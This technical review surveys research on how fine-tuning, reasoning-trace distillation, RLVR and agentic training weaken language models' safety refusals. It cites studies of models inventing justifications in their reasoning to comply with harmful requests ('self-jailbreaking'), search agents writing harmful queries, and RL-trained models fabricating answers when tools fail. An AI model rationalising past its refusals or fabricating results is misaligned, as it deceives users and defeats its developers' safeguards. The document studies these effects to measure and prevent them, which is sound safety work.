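Here $S$ is the model trained only for safety, $H$ is the one trained only for helpfulness, and $S,H$ is the one trained for safety first and helpfulness second. If their safety scores are 2.5, 1.5 and 2.3, the persistence is $(2.3-1.5)/(2.5-1.5) = 0.8$, so 80% of the difference made by safety training remains. The persistence would be 0 if helpfulness training had erased that difference and 1 if it had left the difference unchanged.

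On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted with both values of $\beta$ that Plaut tried, 0.05 and 0.1. Individual results ranged from 64% for Mistral NeMo to 105% for Qwen 2.5. When safety training came second instead, only 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted with the lower $\beta$ and 4% with the higher one. DPO's pull toward its reference model can't explain the difference between the two orders, because it worked the same way in both stages.

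The choice of baseline somewhat inflates the persistence figure. If the original model in the example above had a safety score of 1.7, persistence measured from that score would be $(2.3-1.7)/(2.5-1.7) = 0.75$. Plaut's baseline gives a higher figure whenever training for helpfulness alone leaves a model less safe than the original. Plaut chose this baseline because the original model's score depends on its developer's decisions, while the two extremes come from the same training method.

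Plaut says the result doesn't contradict the findings about chat models, because safety is defined differently for agents. A chat model becomes less safe when it stops refusing harmful requests. Most ToolEmu requests don't call for a refusal, and refusing can even be dangerous, as when a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behavior may overlap more for agents, so that a model trained for safety is already close to a good solution for helpfulness. But the study doesn't establish why safety persisted, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

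The training pairs are another possible explanation. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the instructions for rating helpfulness, and the resulting helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$). Choosing the more helpful of two attempts therefore didn't usually mean choosing the more dangerous one. But when a chat model's training pair consists of one answer that complies with a harmful request and one that refuses it, the more helpful answer is nearly always the less safe one.

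## What does training on long reasoning traces do?

Training a chat model on long reasoning traces usually weakens its refusals, often severely, even when the traces contain only math, science or code. Developers use this training to turn a chat model into a reasoning model. They have a stronger reasoning model solve problems, then fine-tune the chat model on the full solutions, including the false starts and the checking. This is called distillation. It uses the ordinary SFT loss, but a single training answer can run to thousands of words. Training on short math solutions, such as those in GSM8K, usually weakens refusals much less.

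*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, two distilled models that started from the same aligned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives harmful compliance rates according to the HarmBench judge, a model built to classify harmful answers.

| Test (number of requests) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker-32B | s1.1-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
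| BeaverTails (1,000) | 9.9% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| General harmful questions (100) | 10% | 33% | 45% |
| Physical safety (100) | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Controversial topics (40) | 5% | 5% | 30% |

Random variation in sampling typically moves a BeaverTails rate by less than two points, so it can't explain those rises. s1.1-32B did worse than its parent on every list, although its developers trained it on only about 1,000 problems. OpenThinker-32B complied no more often than its parent with the requests about hate speech or controversial topics.

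Cho and colleagues used an unusual prompt in these tests, leaving out each model's normal chat format and adding "Let's think step by step" to every request. Chat models learn to refuse in their own format, so the compliance rates may not match ordinary use. But the parent model got the same prompt, so the format is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise. In the same tests, RLVR barely changed compliance.

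*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the 7-billion-parameter OpenThinker, which also came from an aligned Qwen model and gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the requests in JailbreakBench. Training on traces also weakens safeguards other than refusal. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), toxic output on non-toxic prompts averaged 13.5% for chat models and 40.9% for matching models trained on traces.

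Harmful examples hidden in the training data are an unlikely cause of the weakened refusals. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) ran a keyword search on 10,000 typical distilled examples and flagged 146, nearly all of them science problems that mention ricin.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known distilled models come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used its reasoning model R1 to train six smaller ones. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on StrongREJECT, a list of about 310 harmful requests. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 44.7% for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, to 80.8% for the smallest.

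These rates are high, but they are weak evidence of lost refusals, because DeepSeek built five of the six models from base models that had no safety training. Only the 70-billion-parameter model started from a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two on 350 pairs of responses. It rated the original model's response safer in 45.7% of the pairs, and it rated the distilled model's response safer less often. That suggests the distilled model did become less safe, but Jiang and colleagues had filtered the pairs with a safety judge, so the result doesn't show how much the compliance rate rose.

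Several comparisons in later work use the wrong starting point for the distilled model. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On requests involving deception, the distilled model scored 0.35 for safety and the chat model 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the distilled model was trained from a base model for mathematics, not from that chat model. The same problem arises with the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which complied with 44% of harmful requests in its final answers when Cao and colleagues tested it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with far fewer, but the distilled model was not trained from it.

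### The same problems with and without traces

To isolate the effect of the traces, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, had Qwen3-32B solve about 20,000 math problems and kept only correct solutions. They made a second dataset by deleting the traces and keeping the final step-by-step solutions, then trained three base models on each dataset. Compliance on HEx-PHI rose substantially after training with traces and much less after training without them. Both datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so the mathematics can't explain the difference.

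The traces also made the training answers much longer, so the amount of text may matter as well as the style of reasoning. These were also base models, which refused some harmful requests but had not gone through a chat model's safety training, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in an aligned model.

Ren and colleagues also found that the base models often refused briefly, whereas a model trained on traces might start with warnings, reason that the information was for educational purposes, and then give harmful details. Rule-based searches found this kind of self-justification in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces teach persistence in general, so the model learns to look for ways around obstacles, including refusals.

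### Models that talk themselves into complying

Yong and Bach (2025) studied this behavior in more detail in *Self-Jailbreaking*. The model invents a reason to comply in its reasoning trace, one that the user never gave. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one model supposed the user might be a security professional testing defenses, and then helped. In other traces, models treated a plain request as hypothetical or fictional, or speculated about legal exceptions.

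Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. They report that the reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the models they were trained from. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, so a mostly unhelpful answer counted if it contained one useful detail. The before-and-after comparison is most reliable for the s1.1 models, which were trained from aligned Qwen models.

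GPT-5 also searched the traces for invented justifications. Its labels agreed well with hand labels on 250 traces, and it found 93% of the traces that contained an invented justification. Depending on the model, 20–60% of the harmful answers followed such a trace, so invented justifications are common but leave a large share of the harmful answers unexplained.

The models had not simply copied these justifications. Yong and Bach searched the training data for s1.1 and found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user". In more than 85% of the traces with a justification, the model also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

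A justification could still result from a decision the model had already made. To test this, Yong and Bach took 102 traces with justifications and regenerated each justifying sentence until the model wrote a neutral one. They compared how the two kinds of sentence moved the model's activations along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with seeing a request as harmful. The justifying sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the neutral sentences changed both by 0.2 or less. The justifications therefore affect the model's internal state, but this comparison doesn't show how many final answers would have been different without them. In a further test, pushing the activations back toward perceived harm right after a justification made refusals more common.

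### Counting harm in the trace

When a trace contains harmful help, a refusal in the final answer comes too late, because anyone running an open model can read the trace. If a company hides the traces, as OpenAI did with its o-series models, users see only the answer. Latif and colleagues therefore judge the two parts separately and then combine the labels:

$$h_{\text{any}} = \max\{h_{\text{trace}},\, h_{\text{answer}}\}$$

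Each $h$ is 1 if the text gives substantive help with the harmful request and 0 otherwise.

The combined count is useful for measuring how much harmful help a user can get. But it is a poor measure of lost refusals, because a reasoning model can fail in either its reasoning trace or its final answer, while an ordinary chat model can fail only in its answer. Lost refusals should be measured by comparing the reasoning model's final answers with the chat model's answers.

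The measured unsafe rate depends heavily on whether the reasoning trace is judged along with the final answer. Jiang and colleagues judged both in responses to StrongREJECT prompts from R1 and its six distilled models. Both the trace and the answer were unsafe in 34.8% of responses, only the trace in 22.4%, and only the answer in 1.7%. The unsafe rate is therefore 36.5% if only answers count and 58.9% if either part counts.

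Traces are also hard to judge. Jiang and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama Guard matched the human labels 88.2% of the time, and a search for refusal phrases matched them 70.2% of the time. Latif and colleagues shortened long texts to 6,000 characters before judging them by cutting out the middle, and the removed text could easily contain harmful details. Models also sometimes don't finish their trace, which leaves no answer to judge. VibeThinker-3B gave a recorded answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate requests, and counting the missing answers as safe would lower its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%.

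### New weights, or thinking aloud?

Distillation changes the parent model's weights and also makes it write a trace before answering. Qwen3 models help separate these two changes because users can switch thinking on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 on 1,636 harmful requests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The last column below is the rate with thinking off plus the increase they reported in the combined count.

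| Model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Unsafe traces | Either part unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 43.2% | about 57% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 33.4% | about 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% | about 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 15.5% | about 24% |

Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, though the rise in the 8-billion-parameter model could be chance ($p = 0.0535$). The combined count rose clearly in all four models. In the largest, roughly 8% of requests led to an unsafe answer even though the judge considered the trace safe.

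Other measurements suggest a larger effect. The 8-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 37.1% without thinking to 58.6% with it when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, although that judge may have read the traces as well as the answers. Jia and colleagues also found that the same model was less safe with thinking on. Its score on requests involving deception fell from 0.90 to 0.71, but a reward model produced this score, and it can't be converted into a compliance rate.

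Switching Qwen3's thinking on or off doesn't completely isolate the effect of thinking, because its developers trained it in both modes and may have taught refusals better in one than in the other.

Jiang and colleagues found a far larger effect when they made the R1-distilled models start with an empty trace. The 70-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate on StrongREJECT fell from 44.7% to 0.3%. Part of the fall comes from having no trace to judge, but most of it can't, because more than a third of the answers across the R1 models were themselves unsafe. A response that Llama Guard classifies as safe may be unhelpful without being a refusal, so the model didn't necessarily refuse all the other requests. Still, it could evidently avoid giving harmful help when it answered directly.

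Reasoning step by step is not enough on its own to weaken refusals this much, however. When Cho and colleagues asked the original Qwen model to think step by step, it complied with only 9.9% of the BeaverTails requests, compared with 50.3% for s1.1-32B. The most likely explanation is that training changes what the model writes when it reasons, and the new reasoning leads it to comply.

The change in weights may also weaken refusals before the trace begins. Yong and Bach measured s1.1-7B's activations at the end of a harmful request, before the model had written anything. The activations pointed strongly toward compliance, while those of the aligned model it was fine-tuned from pointed strongly in the opposite direction.

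Further training can complicate the comparison by stopping a model from reasoning. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the R1-distilled Llama model on ordinary instructions, it completed a reasoning trace in at most 50 of 676 answers. They left this model out of their main results because a change in its compliance could come from either weaker refusals or the missing traces.

### Can reasoning strengthen refusals?

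Many researchers expect reasoning to make models safer, since a model that reasons before answering has a chance to notice a harmful request and recall its rules. Latif and colleagues cite deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that trains models to reason about written safety rules, as evidence that this can work. *STAR-S* (2026) describes a related method in which one model writes out its reasoning about safety rules and a second model filters the results, keeping refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones as training data.

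A model can learn long reasoning and still refuse harmful requests. QwQ-32B-Preview and Sky-T1-32B-Flash are reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is also the parent of OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B. Jiang and colleagues found that QwQ responded unsafely to 2.9% of StrongREJECT requests and Sky-T1 to 48.6%. The gap was much smaller on a list of disguised harmful requests, where the rates were 36.0% and 49.6%.

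Longer reasoning can also reduce unsafe responses. When Jiang and colleagues forced the R1-distilled models to continue their traces, the 70-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate fell from 44.7% to 13.1%. The smallest model improved less, from 80.8% to 69.0%. Yong and Bach limited traces to 500 tokens, so the rates they reported might have been lower with longer traces.

The findings may conflict because the content of the training traces matters more than their length. A model trained only on math traces practices finding answers but never practices deciding to withhold them. Yong and Bach tested this by adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to the 1,000 problems used to train s1.1-7B. The new model gave harmful answers to 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B, and did no worse on the reasoning tests. In about 37% of its safe responses, the trace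 still contained an invented justification for complying, but the model refused anyway.

Training on safety reasoning helps some models more than others. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models on STAR-1, the collection from which Yong and Bach took their 50 examples. The average safety score rose by 0.39 in an R1-distilled model but by only 0.02 in IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, which started with a higher score. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits the R1-distilled model better because the collection's traces came from R1.

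Alternatively, the model may mainly need examples of refusing, whether or not they include reasoning about rules. Jiang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on safe responses to 40,000 prompts, about half of them harmful. Training on responses with reasoning traces raised its share of safe StrongREJECT responses from 36.4% to 53.4%, while training on direct responses from GPT-3.5 raised it to 95.2%. The direct responses also cut its score on a coding test from 39.3% to 14.5%, so traces may be more useful for preserving skill than for teaching refusal. A researcher could test whether examples of refusing are enough by repeating Yong and Bach's experiment with 50 plain refusals in place of the 50 examples of safety reasoning.

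## Does reinforcement learning for capability weaken refusals?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (RLVR) seems to weaken refusals, but much less than training on long reasoning traces does. Cho and colleagues claim that RLVR leaves safety intact, citing a theorem and tests of six trained models. But the theorem covers very little, and the chat models they tested became slightly more compliant with harmful requests. Results are mixed for models that learn to use a search engine.

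### Why safety might stay the same

Cho and colleagues treat answering as two steps. The model first picks a path $r$, a general way of responding to the prompt, and then fills in the words. Before training, it picks path $r$ with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(r)$. The path leads to a correct answer with probability $g(r)$ and to a safe answer with probability $s(r)$. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$. The policy that scores best on this objective is

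$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,w(r)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

DPO starts from the same solution, with answers in place of paths. Training adds no new paths. It only reweights the old ones, so that paths with a higher chance of success become more likely. Average safety after training is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$, and subtracting the average from before training gives

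$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance is positive if safe paths tend to succeed more often and negative if unsafe paths do. Cho and colleagues' proof shows that the right-hand side equals the change exactly, including its sign, although they present it as an upper limit on the size of the change.

Suppose a model has only two paths, one safe and one unsafe, and picks each half the time. Only the unsafe path succeeds, and $\beta = 1$. The safe path has weight $e^0 = 1$ and the unsafe path has weight $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the mean weight is 1.86. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1.86 = -0.43$. Dividing it by the mean weight gives $-0.23$, so average safety falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If both paths succeed equally often, their weights are equal, the covariance is zero and safety stays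 at 0.50.

Cho and colleagues argue that the second case is the usual one. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't depend on whether an answer is safe, so success and safety should be statistically independent, and training should leave safety unchanged.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

The main difficulty is that the reward applies only to mathematics or coding prompts. Nearly every path on those prompts is safe, so the covariance is close to zero simply because safety barely varies. This leaves open what happens on harmful requests, where no program checks the answer.

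Cho and colleagues suggest treating the reward as zero outside the trained task. All possible responses to a harmful request then have the same weight, so the optimal policy matches the original model on those requests. But this holds only if the KL penalty also applies to harmful requests, and in practice training computes it only on the training prompts.

The proof also chooses the best path probabilities for each prompt separately, as if the model were a lookup table. The theorem therefore doesn't account for the weights shared across prompts, through which benign training can affect refusals.

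The penalty is also very weak. The appendix gives $\beta$ as 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model. With $\beta = 0.001$, the unsafe path in the example above has a weight of $e^{1000}$, and the best policy never takes the safe path.

For cases where independence fails, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\big(p^*(r)/p_{\text{ref}}(r) - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

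When $\beta$ is tiny, the best policy moves all its probability to the successful paths. If each path always succeeds or always fails, and the model originally solved a share $a$ of its attempts at a problem, then $\chi^2 = (1-a)/a$. For a problem it solved 10% of the time, the bound is 3. Average safety lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only when $a$ is above one half. Even when $a$ is 90%, the bound allows average safety to fall by 33 percentage points, so the theoretical case for safety depends entirely on independence.

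Independence clearly fails for a different kind of refusal, when a model declines to answer because it doesn't know. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn a reward of 0, guessing never earns less than declining and sometimes earns more. Like the safe path in the example, declining then never succeeds.

Results in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with reinforcement learning making models leave fewer questions unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same family and size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On questions both models attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. But a model distilled from R1 with supervised fine-tuning left only 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning isn't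 the only way to cause this drop, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one training stage.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes similar behavior in models trained to use software tools. When a tool failed, the models trained with reinforcement learning often noticed the failure and made up an answer anyway. The paper attributes this to rewards designed on the assumption that every problem has a solution.

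### Six models before and after

Cho and colleagues report that RLVR lowered the harmful compliance rate by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). That average combines three comparisons that start from aligned chat models and three from base models. The table separates them. Its last column covers all 1,418 requests in the five lists, with each list weighted by its length.

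| Starting model | Type | Trained on | BeaverTails | All five lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | math | 26.1% → 28.2% | 26.0% → 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | math, GRPO | 62.6% → 52.6% | 59.8% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | math, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% → 38.0% | 59.8% → 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | aligned | code | 14.3% → 14.9% | 14.5% → 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | aligned | math | 14.3% → 17.1% | 14.5% → 16.9% |
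| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | aligned | math | 9.9% → 15.7% | 9.8% → 13.8% |

GRPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning algorithms. The four rows with no algorithm listed are results from GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt from the model and scores each answer against the average for that prompt.

The average improved only because of the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rarely refused even before this training. Compliance rose in the other four comparisons. One of the two improvements is also doubtful. After REINFORCE++, the HarmBench judge labeled far fewer BeaverTails answers as harmful, but the average score from a second judge, which rates harm from 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.76.

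Among the aligned models, only the 32-billion-parameter model's rise in compliance on BeaverTails is clearly larger than sampling chance would explain. The second judge's average harm rating there also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four lists, that model's compliance changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction. For the model trained on code, the second judge found less harm after training. The effect on these aligned models therefore ranges from almost nothing to a modest loss of refusals. Cho and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much of it depends on the random seed.

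The significance test was for an average rise in compliance across all the comparisons. Two large drops in models without safety training are enough to produce a negative result, even if compliance rose in the aligned models.

Still, the rise to 15.7% is small beside the rises in OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which started from the same model and trained on reasoning traces, but those two also improved much more at mathematics. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the original model scored 13.3%, the RLVR version scored 16.7% (one more problem), and the two trace-trained models scored 53.3% and 60.0%. The RLVR version's scores on two easier mathematics tests rose by less than one point. The RLVR training may have had little effect on refusals because it changed the model little overall.

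The choice of task could also explain part of the result. Cho and colleagues name GSM8K as their training data in one place and a harder set, MATH, in another. SFT on GSM8K also did little harm to most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. If training on short math problems does little damage under either method, reinforcement learning is not what preserved the refusals. The evidence lacks a comparison with SFT on the same problems, with equal improvement in mathematics.

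Nor does RLVR always preserve refusals, since Lu and colleagues' small OLMo 2 models lost some of theirs during reinforcement learning on arithmetic.

### Learning from the model's own answers

If the KL penalty is too weak to protect refusals, a plausible explanation for why RLVR does so little damage is that the model trains on answers it has just written (on-policy data). RLVR then only has to make some of those answers more likely, whereas SFT usually trains the model to reproduce someone else's wording.

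Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a mathematical version of this idea. They show that, under simplifying conditions, on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among all those that always answer correctly. Suppose the starting model solves a problem in its usual wording 30% of the time and in a textbook's wording one time in a million. A policy that always gives the correct answer in the usual wording has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.2$ from the starting model, while one that always gives the textbook's version has a divergence of $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$. Both policies are always right, but on-policy training leads to the first and SFT on the textbook leads to the second.

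One study compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. It tried dozens of settings for each method and used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning. Scores on six general tests fell as SFT improved the new skill, but hardly changed with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another way, because it also makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences on the chemistry task by comparing four methods:

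| Method | Whose answers? | Makes wrong answers less likely? | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | the model's own | yes | little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the model's own | no | little |
| SimPO | other sources | yes | more |
| SFT | other sources | no | more |

The amount of forgetting varied with the source of the answers. But none of the six general tests measured refusals, so the experiment supports the explanation only by analogy.

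Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, came closer. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). For SFT, they used correct answers from a larger Llama model. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The table shows how many points each model gained on the task it was trained on and how many it lost, on average, on the other five tests.

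| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

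Learning less doesn't explain reinforcement learning's advantage here, because it gained more than twice as much as SFT on Countdown. But the losses are averages, which can hide a fall in safety. An average loss of 0.2 points over five tests could include a 5-point fall on one safety test and small gains on the others. Separate safety scores from these runs would be some of the best evidence on whether RLVR preserves refusals.

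Removing the KL penalty made little difference in these experiments, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' results and is further evidence against the explanation Cho and colleagues prefer.

The answers also have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues had the original model answer the training questions once, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers. It still forgot a great deal. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost an average of 14.0 points on other tasks after training on MMLU and 19.5 after training on Countdown. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing. In Fraser and colleagues' experiment, however, training a Llama model on its own answers raised harmful compliance only slightly. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues discarded wrong answers, so the remaining ones were no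 longer typical of the model.

An earlier paper, *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), uses a related method in which the model rewrites each training answer in its own words and then trains on the rewritten version, so that it loses less of its safety training. However, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model's safety can decline when it trains on its own output over many rounds, even if the data is benign. Each round may change the model only slightly while it keeps moving further from the original.

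It is also uncertain whether forgetting depends on the model's distance from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in their language models. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. Their Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 in one run and 6.2 points at 47.8 in another.

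Careful SFT may also close much of the gap. When Joshi and colleagues used SFT to train the same Llama model on MMLU questions, with a low learning rate and small batches, the result came close to the GRPO result in the table. But Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best settings they found for each method, and SFT still caused more forgetting. On-policy training probably has an advantage, but the advantage is unlikely to be as large as a comparison with poorly tuned SFT suggests.

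### Learning to search

Access to tools can weaken a model's refusals even before the model is trained to use them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused fewer harmful requests when they had tools available, and fewer still when told to use them. A study of agent training therefore needs to test the original model with the same tools.

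*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen chat models on about 79,000 trivia and general-knowledge questions. The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question. They received a reward for exactly matching the right answer and a small penalty for bad formatting, and nothing in the reward concerned safety. The main algorithm was PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, but the study also tried GRPO on the larger model.

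The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer, averaged over three runs. GPT-OSS-20B judged whether each answer was unsafe. RRB contains 919 harmful requests. WildTeaming contains 500 requests disguised with role-play and similar tricks.

| Model and test | No search | With search, untrained | After PPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RRB | 29.8% | 39.8% | 51.4% | not tested |
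| Qwen2.5-3B, StrongREJECT | 31.3% | 52.7% | 63.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WildTeaming | 87.0% | 87.5% | 88.6% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RRB | 16.2% | 29.1% | 32.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongREJECT | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildTeaming | 81.7% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 78.8% |

For the larger model on StrongREJECT, the rate rose by 22 points from the plain chat model to the PPO-trained agent. Access to search accounts for 13 of those points and training for 9. Attributing the whole rise to training would make training look more than twice as harmful as it was.

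Zhan and colleagues conclude that training for usefulness makes search agents less safe, but their GRPO results contradict this. After GRPO, the model gave fewer unsafe answers on all three lists than it had with search before training. It had learned about as much as the PPO model, answering 54.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly compared with 54.9%. They gave GRPO a stronger KL penalty (0.05 instead of 0.01) and an extra term to stabilize training, either of which could explain the difference. The GRPO model's safe answers were also less helpful, so it may have become more reluctant to give information.

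The PPO-trained model searched more often than before, and more of its searches were unsafe. Blocking the unsafe searches only lowered the larger model's rate on RRB from 32.4% to 30.5%, so the retrieved documents can't be the main source of the harm. The training must also have changed how the model responds.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found almost no loss of ordinary refusals after similar training. They trained Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on harmful requests from four public lists. A judge scored how strongly each model refused, and they converted the scores to a 0–100 scale. After training, the score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 for Qwen and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama.

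Although the trained Llama model had a high refusal score, it wrote harmful search queries in 57.1% of cases when it had access to the web. When something in the prompt led the models to search before they could refuse, the trained models wrote much less safe queries than the original models did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reward favors queries that closely repeat the question, since those tend to find the answer. A chat model without this training more often turns a question about money laundering, for example, into a search for its legal consequences.

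A test that checks only the final answer would miss this change. The two studies also got opposite results when comparing algorithms. GRPO made queries less safe than PPO did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, but produced the safer agent in those by Zhan and colleagues. The choice of algorithm probably matters less than settings such as the penalty weight and what the researchers count as unsafe.

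### Agents that learn by imitation

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) report much larger changes, but they used SFT. They trained chat models on benign demonstrations of either web navigation or coding tasks, then measured how often each model completed harmful tasks and how often it refused them. The two rates don't add up to 100% because a model can also fail a task without refusing.

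| Model | Harmful tasks | Completed | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
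| Gemini-2.0-flash | code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Completion rates for harmful tasks exaggerate the loss of refusals because they also depend on the model's skill. On the web tasks, Qwen2.5-7B refused more often after training but completed four times as many harmful tasks, because before training it had mostly tried and failed. The refusal rate is therefore the better measure of whether safety training has weakened, though the completion rate is more useful for judging what an agent might do.

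By that measure, the drop in refusals on coding tasks ranged from 3 points in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini to 17 in Gemini-2.0-flash. On the web tasks, only Llama refused less often after training. Several of these models refused fewer than one harmful task in six even before training, so their refusal rates could not fall far. As with search, a model's safety training as a chatbot seems to carry over poorly when it acts on a user's behalf.

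The contrast with the search studies is only weak evidence that imitation damages refusals more than on-policy training does. The tasks, data and tests all differ, and nobody in these studies trained the same agent both ways and compared its refusals.

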